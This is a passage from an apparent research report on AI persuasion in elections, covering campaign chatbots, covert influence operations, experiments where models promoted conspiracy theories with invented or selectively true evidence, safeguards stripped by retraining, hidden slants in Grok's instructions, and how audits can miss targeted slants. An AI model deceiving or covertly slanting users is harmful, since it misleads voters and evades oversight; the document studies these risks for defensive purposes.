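| Election Day | Touching on politics | About 10% |
| Election Day | About elections or voting | More than 5% |

The later analysis defined politics more broadly, which probably explains most of the apparent tenfold rise in how common it was between the spring and October. The tenfold rise in conversations about elections between that week and Election Day is more likely to be real, because Anthropic produced both figures.

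In the October analysis, people asked Claude to choose for them in 0.01% of the 250,000 conversations, or about 25. Free Systems found that 3% of political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation, while most produced an explanation or analysis. But chatbots can persuade people without giving advice, because they persuade mainly with facts. A voter who asks where two candidates stand on housing may decide their vote based on the answer, even if it recommends neither.

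According to Anthropic, people were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote in judicial races and on ballot measures. Kalla and Broockman's research suggests that voters are also easier to persuade in such contests, where they often know little and may have no party label to guide them. A chatbot's answers may therefore matter most in elections that journalists hardly cover, where few people would notice a mistake or a slant.

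These patterns may not hold for other chatbots. Free Systems notes that the usage data OpenAI and Google share do not cover politics in the same way. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* reports an estimate that people ask chatbots 650,000 political questions each week. A Democratic-aligned public relations firm commissioned the study that produced this estimate.

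Campaigns have started trying to influence chatbots' answers. According to the Inquirer, strategists are considering publishing more material online in formats that chatbots are more likely to draw on, such as bullet points. The political scientist Yamil Velez told the paper that chatbots probably favour candidates who are more vocal in the local press and on social media, because their views are easier to find. A chatbot can therefore help one candidate even if the company that runs it doesn't intend it to.

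### Persuasive techniques in ordinary answers

Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, examined how often chatbots use persuasive techniques without being told to persuade. They turned 40 popular Reddit posts into questions about marketing, politics, mental health and general knowledge. Five language models answered them in simulated conversations, with AI also playing the user. One of the five, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then labelled the techniques in each reply. It found at least one technique in 7,654 of the 7,657 replies, compared with 63% of 372 popular human comments on the same posts.

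These numbers are less alarming than they may seem, because the list of 40 techniques included encouragement and logical argument, which appeared in 69% of the replies. A reply that used none of the listed techniques would rarely be very helpful. Poungpeth and colleagues also point out that a reply can contain a persuasive technique without persuading anyone, and their simulation had no real users to persuade.

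The comparison with models told to be persuasive is more informative, and shows that ordinary answers differ from deliberate attempts to persuade. The models told to persuade used framing, which means presenting information so that it favours one interpretation, in about 53% of replies, compared with 34% of ordinary replies. They encouraged the user to reflect in only 4% of replies, compared with about 21% of ordinary ones.

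Ordinary answers also don't all push people in the same direction. If a chatbot's explanation leads one user to favour rent control and another to oppose it, the chatbot has influenced both without changing overall support for the policy.

### Chatbots that text voters

Campaigns start unsolicited text conversations with voters. A person usually writes the first message, and AI takes over if the voter replies, according to NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes chatbots that can hold thousands of conversations a day, record what voters care about and sometimes try to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia, used them despite calling himself "personally pretty against AI".

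Few voters reply when an AI assistant texts them. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, had an AI assistant text more than 1.1 million voters it considered undecided. A little over 10,000, or about 0.9%, responded, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). Tadepalli's essay *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) reports a response rate of 1.7% in one midterm campaign.

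Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, a company that sells AI texting, told NPR that 5% to 10% of people respond. But he also said the company had sent 2.5 million texts and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, about one for every 100 texts. Both figures could be right if each person received several texts.

Suppose a campaign uses a chatbot to text a million voters, and 1.7% of them, or 17,000 people, reply. If talking to the chatbot raises support for the candidate among them by 10 percentage points, the campaign gains 1,700 supporters, and support among the million voters rises by 0.17 points.

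Ten points is a generous assumption. Chatbots have had effects of about that size on policy issues, but their effect in the American presidential race was much smaller, and the participants had agreed to a conversation. Some of the 17,000 replies would presumably just tell the campaign to stop. Santalucia said only 10% to 20% of those who respond exchange ten or more texts. If the chatbot persuades only people who exchange that many, a ten-point effect would gain the campaign 170 to 340 supporters.

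Ordinary text messages may do better than that. They increased turnout in the 2018 midterms by 0.25 percentage points, or 2,500 extra voters per million, according to research reported by Northeastern University (2026). A campaign could therefore gain more votes by texting its own supporters a simple reminder than by having a chatbot argue with undecided voters. However, persuading someone who would otherwise have voted for the rival changes the margin by two votes, twice as much as getting a supporter to turn out.

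Heavy use of AI texting could also make voters less willing to reply. A woman in Cleveland told NPR that political texts, sometimes five a day, made her "super, super annoyed". Jessica Alter, who co-founded a group that helps Democrats with digital marketing, said texting had worked until campaigns overused it. Chatbots make replies cheaper to handle, which gives campaigns a reason to send more texts.

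### What it costs to persuade a voter

Chen and colleagues, who had criticised earlier studies for ignoring the problem of reaching people, tried to include that cost. They estimated that chatbots cost $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaign methods (reported in Simon, 2026, *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*).

Chen and colleagues produced these figures with simulations that combined the cost of reaching voters with the results of survey experiments in which chatbots were about as persuasive as campaign advertisements. The estimates therefore depend on voters responding to a campaign's chatbot much as paid participants do. Chen and colleagues also concluded that campaigns could expand traditional methods much more easily than chatbots.

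The texting example shows how much such estimates depend on their assumptions. At an assumed three cents a text, a million texts cost $30,000, or about $18 per supporter if they win 1,700 supporters. If the chatbot persuades only people who exchange ten or more texts with it, each supporter costs between $88 and $176. These costs double if half the effect fades before election day.

Newer chatbots have been more persuasive than advertisements in experiments, which should lower the cost of winning each vote. But a campaign can win only a limited number of votes this way, even if each one is cheap. Once it has texted every voter whose phone number it has, further texts will mostly go to people who have already ignored it.

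### Advertisements made with AI

Campaigns can find an audience for advertisements more easily, because they can pay to show them to people who are watching something else. Tadepalli reports that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterms, and that Republicans spent about 90% of it. For comparison, campaigns spent $1.9 billion on online political advertising in the 2024 election cycle, according to AEI, an American think tank. At an assumed $20 per thousand views, $187 million would buy more than nine billion views, or about 35 for every American adult.

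Unlike a chatbot, an AI-made advertisement can't answer a viewer's objections. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Fortune, 2026) reports uses of AI ranging from replacing stock footage to fabricating a monologue by a Senate candidate. The fabricated monologue could mislead people about what the candidate has said, but an AI-generated picture of a factory probably persuades people about as well as a photograph of one. Experiments have also found that campaign advertisements have very small effects.

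AI can also help campaigns choose which advertisement to show. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) describes Aaru, a platform that uses AI agents to simulate groups of voters and predict how they will respond to an advertisement. Republicans who have used it say its simulated voters are realistic, but praise from users is weak evidence that its predictions are accurate. If they are, AI could make a campaign more persuasive even if no voter talks to a chatbot.

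### Covert operations

Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on covert influence operations that used ChatGPT, many of them from Russia, China and Iran. In the first report, OpenAI rated five operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 (posts that stay within one community on one platform) to 6 (a campaign that provokes a political response or violence). None scored above 2. Tadepalli adds that many operations used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

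More recent operations have sometimes spread further. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (The Record, 2026) describes a Russian operation that ran a front research centre in Latin America and used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. Some of its claims spread far enough to draw official denials, which suggest that officials took the claims seriously but not that the public believed them. An Iranian operation used seven fake journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under their names. Its AI-written comments on social media attracted little attention. The articles probably had more readers than the comments because the outlets already had an audience.

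Earlier evidence from Russia's campaign in the 2016 American election also suggests that publishing a great deal may achieve little. Eady and colleagues (2023) surveyed about 1,500 Americans during the campaign and matched their answers to the posts they could have seen on Twitter. Only 1% of users accounted for 70% of exposure to Russian accounts, and exposure was concentrated among strong Republicans, few of whom needed persuading to vote for Trump. People also saw far more posts from American news organisations and politicians. The study found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the Russian accounts and changes in attitudes or voting. It could have missed a small effect, and it did not cover other parts of the Russian campaign, such as the theft and release of Democratic emails.

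AI could make such operations cheaper by reducing the staff they need. They could then publish more, but they would still have to find readers. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic tested how well its models could carry out influence operations. Its latest models refused nearly every task when their safeguards were on. With safeguards off, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half of the tasks, although they would still have needed substantial human direction.

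### Assistants that already have an audience

The owner of a popular chatbot already has an audience. In May 2025, for example, Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, made remarks about "white genocide" in replies to people's posts. Elon Musk, who controls X and Grok's developer, xAI, grew up in South Africa and had made similar claims. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation, and promised to publish the instructions in future.

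One change to a chatbot's instructions could therefore affect what it told a very large number of people within hours. But this was clumsy persuasion, since users quickly noticed and many of Grok's replies described the claim as disputed.

A slant is harder to notice when it affects only answers about a particular topic. In February 2025, users found an instruction for Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI blamed an employee and removed the instruction. Someone who asked Grok about misinformation could have received a plausible answer without knowing that it left out those sources.

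The trials by Velez and colleagues suggest that a chatbot's hidden slant has more effect on a topic users are already discussing than on one the chatbot has to raise. According to Futurism, David Rand, who worked on both the policy and election experiments, warned that AI companies could meaningfully change people's minds if they put "a thumb on the scale".

Suppose 50 million voters use the same assistant and a tenth of them ask it about an election. If slanted answers won over 2% of those who asked, which is close to the effect of an open conversation in the American presidential race, one candidate would gain 100,000 supporters. The campaign in the earlier example would have to text nearly 60 million people to gain as many. The company running the assistant would face a considerable risk of being caught, though, because journalists and rival campaigns can ask it the same questions and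 compare its answers.

### Whether attention is the bottleneck

Tadepalli and Simon argue that the main obstacle to AI persuasion is getting people's attention, which experimenters can pay for. Simon adds that changing an opinion someone already holds is harder still. Tadepalli's claim covers only direct communication with people, not other kinds of influence, such as an AI system that controls a social network's recommendations.

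For campaign chatbots, the response rates support them. In Wisconsin, less than 1% of the people the assistant texted replied, so its conversations could not have changed the votes of more than that share, however persuasive they were.

Small effects can still decide a close election. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of nearly six million. But a campaign can't know in advance which election will be that close, and its rivals can use chatbots too.

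People are also consulting chatbots about elections more often. In 2024, elections accounted for less than 0.5% of activity on Anthropic's products overall and just over 1% in the weeks before the presidential vote, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Elections and AI in 2024*. The figure of more than 5% in 2026 covers only Election Day on one product in one country, so it is not directly comparable, but the number of users has also grown. A voter who asks a chatbot a question is already paying attention to it, so the low response rates to campaign texts are weak evidence about how much chatbots influence voters.

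Successful persuasion may also go undetected. Companies that sell AI texting told NPR that their clients don't want publicity, partly because they want to keep their methods secret. OpenAI can report only the covert operations it catches, and it cannot see an operation that runs an open model on its own computers. A lack of reports is therefore not proof that hidden campaigns are failing, or evidence that they are succeeding.

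### What an election result can show

Tadepalli also uses the midterm results as evidence. Republicans did badly even though they paid for most of the AI-made advertisements, and polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Tadepalli argues that if the advertisements had changed many minds late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted.

Neither the result nor the polling error can show whether AI persuasion worked. Republicans might have lost by more without the advertisements. An advertisement that persuaded people in September would already have affected the polls in October. Polls can also be off by several points because some kinds of people refuse to answer or because pollsters misjudge who will vote, and errors that large would hide an effect of 0.17 points. The advertisements are also a poor test of the experimental findings,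 most of which concern chatbots that can reply.

A randomised trial could measure the effect by comparing only people who reply to the opening text. Researchers would send every voter the same text, and the chatbot would then discuss the candidate with a random half of those who reply and something unrelated with the other half. If the effect on people who reply really is 10 points, about 800 completed surveys would be enough to detect it. In the earlier example, that is fewer than one in 20 of the people who replied. If researchers instead randomly chose which voters to text and surveyed everyone, they would need about 2.7 million responses to detect a 0.17-point difference reliably.

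## What weakens AI persuasion

Safeguards can act at any step between a message and an action. Developers can limit what their chatbots will argue, warnings can make users more sceptical, and corrections can reach people before they act on what they heard. Auditors and regulators can try to stop the messages from going out. Researchers have tested limits, warnings and corrections in experiments, but the value of audits and laws is harder to measure.

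### Limits on what a chatbot will argue

Making chatbots more persuasive usually makes them less accurate, so an obvious safeguard is to require accuracy. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, which reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. People named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Only those with ratings between 25 and 75 took part, so that their belief had room to move in both directions. They then talked to a chatbot that the researchers had told to argue for or against the theory.

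In two of the experiments, GPT-4o was allowed to invent evidence. One used a version that FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, had retrained to stop refusing requests, and the other used the ordinary version. Both versions raised belief in conspiracy theories about as much as they lowered it, so OpenAI's normal safeguards did little to stop the model from promoting these theories.

In another experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It argued against conspiracy theories as effectively as before but became much worse at promoting them. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it did not really argue for it, and often ended up arguing against it while laying out the facts. Belief fell by 14 points in those conversations. When it did promote the theory, its effect was 64% of that of ordinary GPT-4o.

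Suppose the ordinary version raises belief by 12 points. With the accuracy instruction, belief rises by 7.7 points in the 85% of conversations where the model argues its assigned side and falls by 14.4 points in the other 15%, so the average rise is about 4.4 points. Weaker arguments account for slightly more than half of the drop from 12 to 4.4 points, and the model's failure to argue its side accounts for the rest.

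The last experiment used four newer models with their normal safeguards on and allowed them to invent evidence. The table covers people whose chatbot was told to promote the theory.

| Model | Conversations in which it tried to promote the theory | False claims | Change in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16.1 |
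| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | -14.0 |

GPT-5.2 usually ignored its instructions and argued against the theory, which shows that a developer can build a capable model that resists such requests. Three other developers had not done so. Claude made far fewer false claims than Grok or Gemini but was at least as persuasive, which again suggests that a chatbot can mislead people without lying.

In the quarter of GPT-4o conversations with the most accurate claims, belief in the conspiracy theory still rose by 5 to 12 points, depending on the experiment. Misleading people with true statements is called paltering. For example, a chatbot could truthfully tell someone that in 1962 American military leaders proposed staging fake attacks as a pretext for invading Cuba, leave out that President Kennedy rejected the plan, and let them draw their own conclusions about the attacks of 11 September 2001.

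Accuracy rules also have limited use in ordinary politics, because there are plenty of accurate arguments on both sides of a debate about immigration or rail fares. They work better against conspiracy theories, most of which conflict with the evidence, so a model that sticks to the facts will have trouble defending them. But some theories in the experiments, such as the claim that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, are not settled enough for a model to dismiss automatically. Someone who wants to spread falsehoods will not add an accuracy instruction, so the developer has to build it in, and FAR.AI's version of GPT-4o shows that retraining can remove such safeguards.

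### What people are willing to repeat

People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe. In the experiment with the four newer models, participants wrote a social media post about their conspiracy theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they were to post it. After a chatbot argued against the theory, the share of people willing to post in support of it fell by 24 percentage points, and the share willing to post against it rose by 22. When Claude or Grok argued for the theory, the share willing to post in support rose by only about 9 points, which could be due to chance. Gemini made no clear difference.

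Costello and colleagues suggest that people worry that sharing something false will hurt their reputation. This worry would slow the spread of a false belief from the person a chatbot persuaded to their friends. However, participants only answered a survey and didn't post anything, and people may be less careful on a real social network.

### Correcting people afterwards

To avoid leaving anyone misled, the researchers also corrected participants whose chatbot had promoted a conspiracy theory. These participants read that the AI might have used false information, then talked to a new chatbot that had the earlier conversation and instructions to rebut each false claim. Afterwards, they typically believed the theory less than they had at the start of the study.

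In the experiment with newer models, people whose first chatbot had argued against the theory went through the same correction procedure, and their belief stayed low, so the correction didn't just reverse the first chatbot's effect.

These conditions were ideal for a correction. It came within minutes, everyone received it, and the second chatbot had access to the first one's exact claims. Outside an experiment, a fact-checker rarely knows who has heard a false claim, and a correction has to compete with other messages for attention. If a campaign's chatbot misleads 10,000 voters and a tenth of them later read a correction, the other 9,000 may stay misled until the effect fades.

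### Warning users

Scepticism about AI seems to offer some protection against persuasion. In the conspiracy experiments, people who trusted AI less changed their beliefs less in either direction. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) used two experiments with 3,208 Americans to test whether a short warning has a similar effect. GPT-4.1 argued about housing policy in one experiment, and Grok 4.5 argued about one of 15 political questions in the other. Before the conversation, some participants read a paragraph explaining that people can prompt language models to persuade or manipulate, and that a model may present information selectively.

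The warnings reduced the change in people's opinions by 48%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Trust in AI fell by less than 1 point on a 0 to 100 scale, which could be due to chance. Some participants also learned which side the chatbot would take, but this did not detectably reduce the change in their opinions any further.

The reduction averaged about 2 points on a 0 to 100 scale. People who saw no warning moved by an average of 8.4 points, so this is a reduction of about a quarter, not a half. The two fractions differ because the averages give different weight to the two experiments, and the 8.4 is very imprecise.

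On the other hand, even the 48% could be too low. The chatbot argued against the participant's initial view unless that view was near the middle of the scale. People who give an extreme answer often give a milder one when asked again, even if nobody tried to persuade them. A warning cannot prevent that part of the change, so the warning may have blocked more than 48% of the actual persuasion.

The participants read the warning just before a single conversation. Someone who opens a chatbot ten times a day would probably stop reading the same warning within a week. A warning also offers no protection against a persuader who doesn't show it, such as a scammer or a foreign government with its own chatbot.

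### Whether warnings also block the truth

Orchinik and Rand tested political questions on which both sides have reasonable arguments, and did not test whether a warning also makes people less willing to accept a correct answer. The closest evidence is *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026). Its 2,144 American participants each held at least one belief that mainstream academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. GPT-4.1, instructed to stay truthful, argued for the economists' view.

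Before the conversation, some people read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. Others read this and also read about the politics of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, with a photograph of him beside a politician from that party (Donald Trump for Democrats, Nancy Pelosi for Republicans). Altman had given money to both sides, so the researchers could make either case without lying.

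The stronger warning reduced persuasion by 28%. Without any warning, 34% of people completely gave up their misconception, compared with 22% of those who saw the stronger warning. People who saw the stronger warning also wrote more and argued back more. Their trust in AI fell slightly, by 0.10 standard deviations, and they were less willing to let AI challenge their views again.

A warning can make people resist good arguments as well as bad ones. Suppose a chatbot changes 100 people's minds, leaving 80 with a more accurate belief and 20 with a less accurate one. A warning that halves both numbers would keep 10 people from adopting a less accurate belief and 40 from adopting a more accurate one. The same warning would be worth having on a chatbot that misled most of the people it persuaded.

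In the same experiment, a more general notice that AI systems may be biased despite their designers' efforts had no detectable effect. The warning in Orchinik and Rand's experiments was general too, but it raised the possibility that someone had told the chatbot to manipulate its users. People may respond more to a hidden motive than to accidental bias. But the topics also differed, so the wording may not be the reason for the different results.

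Ideally, a warning would make people examine the evidence more closely, and strong evidence would still persuade them. This may be possible, since forewarning people in the earlier debunking experiments did not substantially reduce the AI's effect.

Politicians can also warn people about AI. DiGiuseppe and Robison note that Trump has frequently called AI "woke", while prominent Democrats have criticised it for reproducing racial and other biases. Supporters who believe such claims will be harder for a chatbot to persuade, whether it is trying to deceive them or to correct a false belief.

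### Auditing a chatbot from outside

Users normally see only their own conversations, so they may not notice that a chatbot's answers have changed. An outside auditor could check for changes by asking the chatbot the same questions every week, such as what the arguments are for and against a wealth tax. The auditor would ask each question many times from new accounts and compare the answers over time.

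One odd answer would be weak evidence of a change, because chatbots word their answers differently each time. Suppose half of the answers normally lean in favour of the tax. The auditor would need about 390 answers from before the change and 390 from after it to reliably detect a rise to 60%. Software could collect these cheaply.

A change would not prove that anyone had slanted the chatbot on purpose, because developers update their models often and news can change what a good answer is. The auditor could therefore put the same questions to rival chatbots and ask matching questions about opposing candidates. If every chatbot becomes more critical of a politician in the week of a scandal, the news is the likely cause. But a developer should have to explain why its chatbot alone became more critical when there had been no scandal.

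A slant that affects only a few people is much harder to find. If a company slants answers for one user in 1,000, an auditor with 100 randomly chosen accounts has about a 10% chance of including at least one of those users. A 95% chance would take about 3,000 accounts, and the auditor would still have to distinguish the slanted answers from ordinary variation. If the company uses months of conversations to decide whom to target, for example by picking undecided voters who worry about crime, new test accounts may never be targeted.

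A chatbot that raises a subject only when the conversation offers an opening, as in the basic income trial, is also hard to catch. An auditor might have found the slant quickly by asking it directly about basic income, but would have needed to know which subject to test. To detect this kind of persuasion, auditors would need conversations donated by real users, or access to the company's instructions and records. Even published instructions would not reveal a slant that came from training.

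Companies also test their own models. Google DeepMind has released the materials from its manipulation experiments so that others can repeat them (King, 2026, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*). But tests that count manipulative tactics could miss much of a chatbot's influence, because telling the model to use them made little difference in those experiments.

### The European ban and code of practice

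The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since 2 February 2025 (Radel-Cormann, 2025, *Prohibited AI practices*). The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, explains in *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* that the ban applies only if several conditions are all met. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. These must seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The ban also covers techniques that have these effects without the company intending them.

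The European Commission's non-binding guidelines distinguish manipulation from "lawful persuasion", which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) summarises as presenting arguments that appeal to reason and emotion while explaining what the AI system is for. A campaign chatbot that states its purpose and gives accurate information should therefore be legal, however many voters it persuades. Many of the largest effects in experiments came from similar conversations, although some of those chatbots hid their purpose or made false claims.

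The requirement of significant harm also makes the ban hard to apply to politics. The guidelines describe physical, psychological and financial harm, which fits a chatbot that causes someone to lose their savings better than one that changes a vote. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the example that political targeting based on automated profiling could significantly affect citizens without causing significant harm. Denemark (2025), in *Regulating the Unseen*, also criticises the concept of significant harm as ambiguous when applied to disinformation.

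The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for developers of the most advanced models. The people who led the drafting write in the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the *Safety & Security Chapter* that they expected its obligations to cover only about 5 to 15 companies. Companies following the code must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. If a company finds the risk unacceptable, it must reduce the risk and assess the model again.

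The code leaves companies much freedom to decide what counts as harmful manipulation. EPD's *Democracy and Electoral Processes GPAI comment* (2025) argues that the code's language on democratic processes is too abstract and should name specific threats to elections, such as vote suppression.

### What the companies have promised

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a threshold for manipulation, which the company calls exploratory. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and severe harm could reasonably result. The company would then have to add safeguards and make a documented case that the remaining risk is acceptable before releasing the model to the public.

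This threshold is hard to meet because it requires changes in both opinions and actions, and chatbots in Google DeepMind's experiments changed far more opinions than actions. The company also compares the harm with what would happen without generative AI, and may accept more risk if rival models are already as capable. A critical analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, points out that the framework relies on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability.

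OpenAI's original *Preparedness Framework* listed persuasion as one of four risks to track, alongside cybersecurity, biological and other weapons, and model autonomy. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had said it would not release a model that posed more than a medium risk. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed persuasion from the list. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations into misuse.

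Under the new policy, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. The company did not explain which criterion persuasion failed to meet. The last criterion seems the most likely, since opinions usually change gradually and often change back, though an election result is much harder to reverse.

OpenAI restored harmful manipulation to its list of risks in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote partly to comply with the European code. The framework names it as one of four major risks and defines it to include election interference and influence operations. But OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and has not set levels of manipulative ability that would trigger particular safeguards, though it has done so for cyberattacks. It argues that monitoring models after release addresses many of these risks better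 than testing them beforehand.

This is reasonable for influence operations, which depend mostly on reaching an audience. But the monitoring doesn't protect outsiders if OpenAI itself slants a model. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but that most such measures are still voluntary.

The table gives a rough idea of what these rules cover, although courts and regulators could interpret the European ban differently.

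| Kind of persuasion | European ban | Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's policies |
|---|---|---|
| A campaign's chatbot argues openly and accurately | No | OpenAI restricts campaign use |
| A chatbot invents evidence for a conspiracy theory | Only if significant harm is likely | Partly, through rules on model behaviour and misuse |
| A company secretly slants its assistant's political answers | Possibly, but harm would be hard to show | Mostly no, since they focus on misuse by others |
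| A scammer uses a chatbot to win a victim's trust and savings | Yes | Partly, through monitoring for misuse |
| An assistant's flattery feeds a user's delusion | Possibly, since intent is not required | Partly, through rules on model behaviour |
| A foreign government runs an open model on its own computers | Possibly, but it would be hard to enforce | No |
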